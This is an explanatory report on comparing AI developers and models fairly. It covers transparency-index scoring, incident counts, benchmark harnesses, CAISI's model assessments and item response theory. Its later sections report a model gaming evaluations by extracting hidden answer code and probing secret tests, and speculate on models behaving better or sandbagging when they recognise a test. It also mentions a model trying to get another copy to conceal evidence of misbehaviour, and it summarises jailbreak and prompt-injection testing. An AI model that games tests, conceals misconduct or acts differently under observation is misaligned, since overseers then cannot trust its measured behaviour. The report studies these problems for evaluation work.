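Some evidence that looks missing is only hard to find. Wan and colleagues searched the public record themselves for six companies and had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. For each company, the agent found more relevant information on an average of 13 of the 100 questions, and the researchers found more on an average of eight. The researchers then showed all 13 companies their draft scores. The companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. An assessor who doesn't ask for corrections will wrongly record a good deal of information as undisclosed.

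Assessors commonly handle information that is still missing in one of four ways. They score it zero, leave it out of the calculation, estimate it, or report bounds, meaning the lowest and highest scores the party could have.

Suppose an assessor applies 20 equally weighted criteria to two companies. For company A, 16 are observable and A meets 11 of them. For company B, only 8 are observable and B meets 6.

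| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score missing evidence as zero | 11/20 = 55% | 6/20 = 30% | A |
| Leave it out | 11/16 = 69% | 6/8 = 75% | B |
| Estimate that half of the hidden criteria are met | 13/20 = 65% | 12/20 = 60% | A |
| Report bounds | 55% to 75% | 30% to 90% | Undecided |

Only the assumption about the hidden criteria changes from row to row. Scoring them as zero assumes that a company meets none of them, while leaving them out assumes that it meets them as often as the visible ones. If *q* is the share of hidden criteria that each company meets, A's score is (11 + 4*q*)/20 and B's is (6 + 12*q*)/20. B scores higher than A only if *q* is above 62.5%. If an assessor publishes this threshold, readers can judge whether B is likely to meet that many of its hidden criteria.

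**Scoring silence as zero** suits decisions in which the party has to prove its case, such as an application for a licence. It also gives companies a reason to disclose what they do well. But a company that admits to a failure gets the same score as one that says nothing. And if a company has a legitimate reason for its silence, an assessor who gives it a zero is making a claim about its conduct without knowing whether the claim is true.

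**Leaving it out** is fair if the reason for the gap has nothing to do with how the party would have scored, as when a test run crashes. The apparent zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the HELM Safety scores is an example. It also works for criteria that don't apply to a party. But it is dangerous when companies choose what to show. If A withdrew its evidence on the five criteria it fails, its score would rise from 69% to 100% with no change in its conduct, while under the zero rule it would stay at 55%. B's 75% may have arisen this way, since the eight visible criteria could be the ones on which B looks best.

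**Estimating** requires the assessor to say how likely a silent company is to meet a criterion. Suppose that half of all companies have a good whistleblowing policy, and that 80% of those publish it. Out of 100 companies, 40 publish a policy, 10 have one but don't publish it, and 50 have none. The probability that a silent company has a policy is then 10 in 60, or 17%, so silence is strong evidence that it has none. Suppose also that half of all companies use a certain defence against jailbreaks, but only 10% of those describe it in public. Of the 95 silent companies, 45 have the defence. The probability is then 47%, close to the 50% for all companies, so silence is hardly any evidence that a company lacks the defence.

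If all the hidden criteria were like the whistleblowing policy, A would score 58% and B 40%. If they were all like the jailbreak defence, the scores would be 64% and 58%. Such estimates use all the available knowledge, but the assessor needs a source for the starting figures. Companies that disclose a lot are a poor source, because they probably differ from companies that disclose little.

**Reporting bounds** requires no guess about the hidden criteria. A's lower bound of 55% assumes it meets none of its four hidden criteria, and its upper bound of 75% assumes it meets all four. B has twelve hidden criteria, so its range is three times as wide. The ranking is certain only if one party's lower bound is above the other's upper bound, and here the ranges overlap. The width of each range also shows how much of the score depends on what the party did not disclose. In the AI Safety Index, the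 companies that didn't return its survey would probably have the widest bounds.

A buyer can use a range of 30% to 90% to decide what to ask, even though a buyer who has to choose by Friday may find the range itself useless. If A met none of its four hidden criteria, B would need to meet six of its twelve to overtake A, and if A met all four, B would need ten. If B's answers show that it meets only two, and the buyer can believe those answers, A is ahead however many of its own hidden criteria it meets. An assessor can also print an estimate inside each range, as long as the range isn't moved to a footnote.

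Whichever rule the assessor prefers for scoring nondisclosure, the score sheet should mark each item as met, not met, not disclosed or not applicable. Readers can then apply a different rule to the same sheet, which they couldn't do if the assessor had entered zero for both "not met" and "not disclosed".

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The transparency index uses the zero rule. This is correct for its purpose because the index measures disclosure, so a company that doesn't disclose something has failed the question. Of the 100 yes-or-no questions, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how the model is used and the company's policies. Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the others by discussion.

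| Company | Total (of 100) | Report first written by | Risks and model safeguards (of 10) | Monitoring after release (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | 9 | 7 |
| Writer | 72 | Company | 4 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | 6 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers | 7 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | Company | 3 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers | 2 | 0 |
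| Meta | 31 | Company | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 40.69. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. The team wrote reports on six others because of their importance. The remaining ten have no score. They include Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to report, so the table can't show whether either is more open than xAI.

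Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. One possible reason is that a company can disclose facts in its own report that no outside search could have found. Another is that the companies that declined to write one may be more secretive in general. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six questions that a company can satisfy only by publishing something, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. Writing its own report gives a company little advantage on these questions, but self-reporting companies still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of 6 compared with 3.5. That gap is proportionally less than half as large as the gap in total scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

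This affects some comparisons more than others. OpenAI's three-point lead over DeepSeek could easily come from OpenAI having written its own report. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more secure, because Anthropic scored 11 points higher even though the researchers wrote its report. OpenAI disclosed enough where Anthropic didn't on only two questions.

### How much of the fall was real

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and the fall made headlines. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) cautions readers about comparing the two numbers because the criteria changed. The set of companies also changed, which explains most of the fall.

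Only nine companies appear in both editions. Their average dropped by about 6 points, to 49. The five companies that left had averaged about 63, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. So about 11 points of the total 17-point fall come from comparing different companies.

The remaining 6 points are also an imperfect measurement, because most of them come from Mistral. It fell by 37 points, while the other eight companies fell by about 2 on average. Part of Mistral's drop reflects a change of product, since the index assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by less than 2 points on average, but individual scores changed much more: IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and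 OpenAI 14.

The questions also changed, with 55 of the 100 new, 36 revised and nine left the same. The researchers made several stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The totals therefore don't show how much of a drop in a company's score came from disclosing less and how much came from harder questions.

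An earlier change of method had the opposite effect. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to submit reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), information that companies first disclosed in that process added 14.2 points to the average. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44. Asking for reports therefore increased the openness that the index was measuring. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports then fell from 74% for the 2024 edition to 30% for 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

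Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. These comparisons are better evidence than the average score because they hold the company and the subject constant, as a claim about decline requires.

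### Why transparency is not safety

The index gives a company a point for publishing information, whatever that information shows. A developer that released alarming results from its risk tests would get the same point as one that released reassuring results. The 2024 edition explains that several developers of open models used no safeguards and missed points on safeguards because they hadn't said so.

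Many of the questions also have little to do with severe risks. They ask about water use, the company's organisation chart and the cost of building the model. The public may reasonably want to know these things, but IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its model is safer than Anthropic's. On the ten questions about risks and model safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI get seven points each and Writer gets four, although Writer ranks second overall. Even these ten questions measure what the companies disclose about their safety work, not how good it is.

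Transparency still has some value as evidence, since outsiders can find mistakes in published tests. An assessor can therefore include disclosure in a safety comparison as a separate criterion with a published weight. If nondisclosure also lowers the score on every other criterion, the assessor counts it many times and produces another transparency index instead of a safety comparison.

### When the more open party looks worse

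A party usually scores lower when it doesn't disclose test results or policies, but it tends to score higher when it doesn't disclose incidents, because an incident that nobody reports doesn't count against it.

Public records of AI incidents are growing. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. A separate count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, so the two must be counting very different things. The increase within each record is also hard to interpret, because more people use AI and more of what goes wrong is recorded.

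Companies are also harder to compare because some look harder for incidents than others. Suppose company A has 10 incidents, detects 8 and publishes all 8, while company B has 30, detects 6 and publishes 3.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 30 |
| Detected by the company | 8 | 6 |
| Published | 8 | 3 |

A's public record looks almost three times as bad as B's, even though B has three times as many incidents. A law that forced both companies to publish every incident they detect would not be enough to correct this, since A would still have 8 incidents on record and B only 6. B's record would look worse than A's only if B detected more than 27% of its incidents.

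If the assessor knew both rates, they could calculate the actual number of incidents by dividing the published number by the share of incidents detected and the share of those published. This gives 8/0.8 = 10 for A and 3/(0.2 × 0.5) = 30 for B. In practice the rates are uncertain. If B detects between 10% and 60% of its incidents and publishes between half and all of those, it could have had anywhere from 5 to 60 incidents. A published count alone gives a lower bound on the number of incidents but no upper bound.

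Outside reports can narrow the range. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. An assessor can compare a company's own list of incidents with one compiled from customers, courts and the press in a similar way. If outsiders found five incidents at A and four of them are among the eight that A published, A's list seems to cover about 80% of the total, which implies around 10 incidents. If outsiders found ten at B and only one is on B's list of three, the estimated total is around 30. The method assumes the two lists are independent. It will underestimate the total if journalists mostly write about incidents companies have already announced, and it is very rough with numbers this small.

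The assessor also needs to know how much people use each product. If B had six times as many users as A, its 30 incidents would be half as many per user as A's. Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model, so outsiders can rarely make this correction.

What companies say about monitoring gives some idea of how reliable their incident records are. The last column of the index table covers seven questions about what a company does after release, including whether it discloses security incidents and cases of misuse and whether it rewards people who find flaws. IBM got all seven points and OpenAI five, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI got none. If one of these last four companies reports few incidents, that is not evidence that few occurred. The scores again measure only disclosure, and a company might monitor its products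 well without describing how.

How each incident came to light also matters. A company that finds and announces a problem itself has shown that its monitoring worked at least once. If a victim or a newspaper revealed the problem first, the company either missed it or kept it quiet. The assessor should record who discovered the incident, when the company knew and when it told the people affected, because an announcement made the day before a newspaper publishes the story is hardly voluntary. Companies can also report many trivial incidents to look open, so credit for reporting should depend on how serious the incidents are.

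An assessor should score a harm and the company's reporting of it under separate criteria, so that honesty about a serious harm does not excuse it. An index that subtracted a point for every published incident would take eight points from A and three from B. A could then raise its score by five points by withholding five incidents, without making users any safer.

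## Testing models under the same conditions

Testing a model makes an assessor less dependent on what the developer chooses to publish. But a test score depends on both the model and the test conditions, such as filters, prompts and time limits. Two scores are comparable only if these conditions were the same, or if the assessor explains how they differed. In 2026, changing the test software raised one model's score on a well-known benchmark from 62.7% to 99.9%.

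### Settings to keep equal or declare

An assessor should record at least these settings for every model in a comparison.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release, numerical precision of the parameters, reasoning level |
| Route of access | The developer's interface, another company's servers or the assessor's own |
| System-level safeguards | Which filters were on, and who chose them |
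| Harness | Software, tools and prompts, and what the model can remember between steps |
| Token budget | How much text the model may read and write on each task |
| Elicitation | Who tuned the prompts and settings, and how much effort each model got |
| Contamination | Whether the model could have met the test items in training |
| Cheating | How the tester looked for it and how it counted in the score |

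Some of these conditions can affect scores more than the choice of model does. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government unit that tests AI models, ran the maths tests with a prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer. The prompt asks for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The five models in the results table were at most four points apart on each of the three maths tests, so dropping the prompt for one of them could easily have changed the order.

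CAISI also limits how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can process on each task, and it weights them differently. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each token it reads counts 23% the first time, plus 2% every time the model reads it, including the first. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million different ones, but rereads them so often that it reads 20 million in total. It has used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under the limit of 1 million that CAISI set for two of its benchmarks. A model that plans in fewer words has more tokens left for further attempts.

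CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, tend to be lower than other testers' scores. CAISI suspects that its system prompt, harness and token budget explain the difference. An assessor therefore shouldn't compare CAISI's score for one model with another tester's score for a rival. Scores from the same tester may not be comparable either if the test has changed. CAISI added questions to its censorship test before measuring the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, and it warned readers not to compare the results directly with those in its earlier report.

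If testers don't draw out a model's full abilities, it can seem safer than it is, for example by appearing less able to help with a cyberattack. A developer that gives testers instructions and a suitable version of its model may therefore get a more alarming result than one that offers no help. METR, a research group that measures how well AI systems work on their own, lists its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships with the developers, but lists no company involvement for DeepSeek and Qwen.

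### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports the model's results on a set of games that ARC Prize keeps largely private. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history into a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

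| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

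Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Surprisingly, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest in both harnesses, and the run with effort set to none was the most expensive. An assessor who sets the same reasoning level for two models therefore can't assume that they cost about the same to run.

OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's model at the time, had to work out each game anew from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public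 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later confirmed that these features make a large difference.

ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness tests how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what the developer's customers get. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI quoted the 99.9% when it launched Astra, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison. Astra's improvement is still very large when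 both models use the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

The risk is greater when comparing models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.16%, but the software maker Strands Agents claims that the same model scored 99.95% with the company's own harness. Because this is a vendor's claim about its own product, it needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, the gap between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.16% mostly reflects a difference in harnesses.

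Giving every model the same harness isn't necessarily fair. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it may handicap them more than models trained differently. An assessor can instead give each model the best harness available for it. This is usually the better choice when testing for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker will use whatever works. The assessor then has to put equal effort into each model and report how much effort that was.

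### Scoring a model that cheats

Cheating was another problem when METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were checking.

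METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how these attempts count:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates for Sol a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The other two estimates are several times as high.

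The rule for scoring cheating can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A solves 50 properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, while model B solves 60 and fails 40 without cheating. If cheating counts as failure, B leads by 60% to 50%. If the assessor discards the 20 attempts in which A cheated, A leads by 62.5% (50 out of 80) to 60%. If cheating counts as success, A leads by 70% to 60%.

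Counting cheating as failure shows whether a model can do the work as intended, which is what an employer wants to know. But it can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success overestimates the model, since finding the answer key to a programming task isn't evidence of being able to program. Discarding the attempts is neutral only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. Discarding Sol's attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a strong model. Leaving undisclosed criteria out of a company's score is the same mistake when the gaps aren't random.

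Assessors can report the rate of cheating separately from the capability score. A buyer may care more about the cheating rate than the score, since an agent that looks for the answer key in a test might also take shortcuts at work. But the detected rate depends on how thoroughly the tester checked and how much it could see. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which probably made cheating easier to recognise than from the model's actions alone. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. A fair comparison of cheating rates therefore needs the same instructions, the same view of the reasoning and the same amount of checking for every model.

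### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is a useful case because CAISI describes its settings in detail. (CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, now calls itself CAISSI.) Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

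CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud interfaces. It downloaded the parameters of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on servers it controlled. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version that uses less precise numbers, because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its customers.

In the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. In the safeguard tests, the US models had the same filters as their public versions. The Chinese models had no added filters in these tests, just as they wouldn't if someone downloaded them and ran them unchanged. All the models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them.

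CAISI's safeguard tests compare an American product with a downloaded Chinese model. This comparison is reasonable for someone who worries about criminals, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 but has to use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's filters. It is less useful for a company that plans to buy GLM-5.2 as a service from Z.ai or run it behind its own filter. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's service and warns that the results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

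A like-for-like table would compare the models within each row:

| Setup | What it shows | US closed models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service, with its filters | What the public product does | CAISI tested safeguards | Not tested |
| Trained refusals, no added filters | What the model does by itself | CAISI tested capabilities only | CAISI tested both |
| Refusals removed, no filters | What someone with the parameters can make of it | Not tested | Not tested |

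Two of these gaps are easier to close than the third. CAISI could send the same questions to Z.ai's service, and it already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters. It would need the developers' help to test closed models with their refusals removed. For GLM-5.2, the bottom row matters most in practice, because anyone with the parameters can remove the model's refusals. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

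The comparison also can't separate the effect of a model's nationality from that of its openness, because the US models that CAISI names in the safeguard tests are all closed and the Chinese ones are all open. Testing an American open-weight model under the same conditions would help separate the two. One candidate is OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI included in the 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models that NIST announced.

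CAISI found mixed results when it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. An assessor who had used only the questions would have judged its safeguards much stronger. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

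On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct or show whether the American models did better because of their training or their filters. Running the same questions with the filters off would settle the second question.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI had a program search for new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

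To check its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition maths). If CAISI had misconfigured the servers, or if the compressed version were much worse, CAISI's scores should have been lower than Z.ai's. The check is weaker evidence about tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, since a harness can work well for exam questions but poorly for agents.

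Repeating a measurement can also give a different result. In the July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development, with a standard error of 0.9 points. About two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24% for the same model. The difference is larger than expected from the standard error, so some setting may have changed. Kimi K3 scored 32%, which is higher than either figure for GLM-5.2.

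### Turning results into one scale

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

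*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of which models solved which tasks. For the GLM-5.2 report, the table covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the method adjusts for how hard each model's tasks were.

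CAISI reports ability in points. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A lead of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of 10, about 3.16. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so that its odds are 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of 3.16 and solves the task 3.16/4.16 = 76% of the time. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 and solves it 10/11 = 91% of the time. The same lead changes the probability less when a task is very easy:

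| Weaker model's success rate | Model 200 points higher | Model 400 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The formula assumes that if task X is easier than task Y for one model, it is easier for every model. It also assumes that a model with a higher score is more likely to succeed at every task than a model with a lower score, whether the task is in maths or hacking.

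Real models don't fit this formula neatly. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 points and V4 Pro at 800. Opus 4.6 should therefore have about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving any task. But V4 Pro scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in maths. On one of these, SMT 2025, Opus 4.6 solved 94% of the problems and V4 Pro solved 96%. If the problems were all equally hard, the formula would predict about 83% for V4 Pro. The 199-point gap is therefore little help to someone choosing a model for maths. V4 Pro was well behind on cyber tasks, on translating programs between programming languages, and on abstract puzzles.

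Specialisation breaks the common order, and so do wrong answer keys, because strong models tend to give the right answer and lose the point. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the responses of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for questions on which stronger models were less likely to match the answer key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys, judged against labels that a strong AI model had compiled. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a related check, in which a negative correlation between two tasks is a warning sign. If the simple formula holds, models that solve one task should also be more likely to solve any other.

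Contamination can also break the order of difficulty, since a model may find a hard question easy if it saw the question in training. Land and Bikel found a model that agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, while its peers agreed with 38%. The model may have seen the benchmark's data, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, and the responses alone can't show which. Refusals affect the scale in a similar way, because a cyber task looks harder for a model that could have solved it but refused. This is a good reason to switch the filters off in capability tests.

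CAISI chose the simplest version of item response theory, which treats all tasks as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. More complex versions give more weight to tasks that separate them well. According to *Position* (2025), two models with the same accuracy can then get different ability scores. Different scores may be justified, but they are harder to explain to someone who sees that both models got the same number of answers right.

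The number of models also matters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions. Methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes produced unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. CAISI's set has only 35 models, many of them closely related and from the same few companies.

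Confidence intervals don't cover all of this uncertainty. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The distinction matters for SMT 2025, which has only 58 problems. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and reported a wider interval than for other models, but they still assumed that skill at writing exploits reflects general cyber skill. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploits, its overall ability could be outside the interval.

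### Objections to the DeepSeek V4 Pro report

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda and points to an independent index with a different trend. A government agency that compares its own country's companies with foreign rivals has a possible motive for bias, which is a reason to check its method but doesn't show where the method went wrong.

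Brand and Lambert (2026) give more specific reasons for doubt in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They trace the large gap in points to three benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, and estimated the rest with item response theory. PortBench, the test of moving programs between languages, is CAISI's own and not public. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, CAISI averaged the scores differently from the official leaderboard.

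CAISI's weighting gives these benchmarks a lot of influence. It counts its five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the report's nine benchmarks, had as much weight as the three maths tests combined. V4 Pro did best on the maths tests. CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would rule out choosing tests because DeepSeek did badly on them, but equal weights may still not suit every reader.

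Brand and Lambert also object to CAISI's simple harness. In coding tasks, the model gets a command line and a fixed token budget, although developers train their models for richer software such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert mention a real project that changed about a million lines of code to move the software tool Bun from one programming language to another. Results from simple setups make such work look impossible. CAISI's scores therefore probably understate what all the models can do. It's less clear whether they understate V4 Pro more than its American rivals, since better harnesses could also widen the gap. The two critics disagree about how close open models are to closed ones.

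The cost comparison also covers only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI left out those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI had good reason to look for a model of similar ability, but a single comparison can't show how V4 Pro's costs compare with those of American models in general.

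Which model costs less also depends on the kind of work. At the prices CAISI used, a job with 100,000 tokens of new input and 10,000 tokens of output costs about 21 cents with V4 Pro and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A job that rereads 1 million stored tokens and writes 10,000 costs about 5 cents with V4 Pro and still 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. In practice, the models would also use different numbers of tokens. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its comparison omits the money a customer would lose on failed attempts.

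PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are sensible or its scoring is correct. But if CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would stop being informative. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind the older Opus 4.6 (75% against 79%), but on PortBench it was 18 points behind (42% against 60%). Either contamination of the public test or a real weakness at the longer and less familiar work in PortBench could explain the difference. Only someone who can inspect both tests could find out.

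A tester can publish more than an average score without publishing everything. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results question by question, so that others can examine whether each item works as intended. Land and Bikel's method needs only a table of which models got which items right, so a tester could publish that table without revealing the questions, and an outside reviewer could then read the suspicious items in confidence. The method would need some adapting for PortBench, which awards partial scores. CAISI has said it will publish a detailed description of PortBench, and it could also release old tasks once it has replaced them.

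### Models that recognise a test

Even identical conditions can produce an unfair comparison if one model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that does this could behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

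Suppose model A breaks its instructions in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. An assessor will see it break its instructions in 2% of test tasks. Model B never recognises a test and breaks its instructions in 4% of all tasks. In testing, A breaks its instructions half as often as B, but in ordinary use it does so two and a half times as often. As with undetected incidents, an assessor who knew that A fails to recognise 20% of tests could calculate its true rate (2%/0.2 = 10%).

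That share is very hard to measure. Testers who can see a model's written reasoning can search it for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Testers can also make tests look more like ordinary work, or compare the results with records of how the model behaves in real use, though outsiders usually don't have those records.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided penalising the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning, since that could have taught it to hide its intentions. OpenAI also monitored its own staff's use of the model and told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR expects this monitoring would also have caught more dangerous tendencies.

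If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR might be more worried, because the model could have become either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. The later model would score higher either way in a comparison based only on test results. METR considers it impossible to tell which had happened with ordinary pre-release tests, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

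## Obtaining non-public information from developers

An assessor needs a developer's consent to see its internal systems, unless a law requires the developer to give access. Developers usually attach conditions, many of them about what the assessor may publish. A comparison is harder to arrange than a review of one company because the assessor needs the same access, on the same conditions, from competing companies.

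### What each kind of access adds

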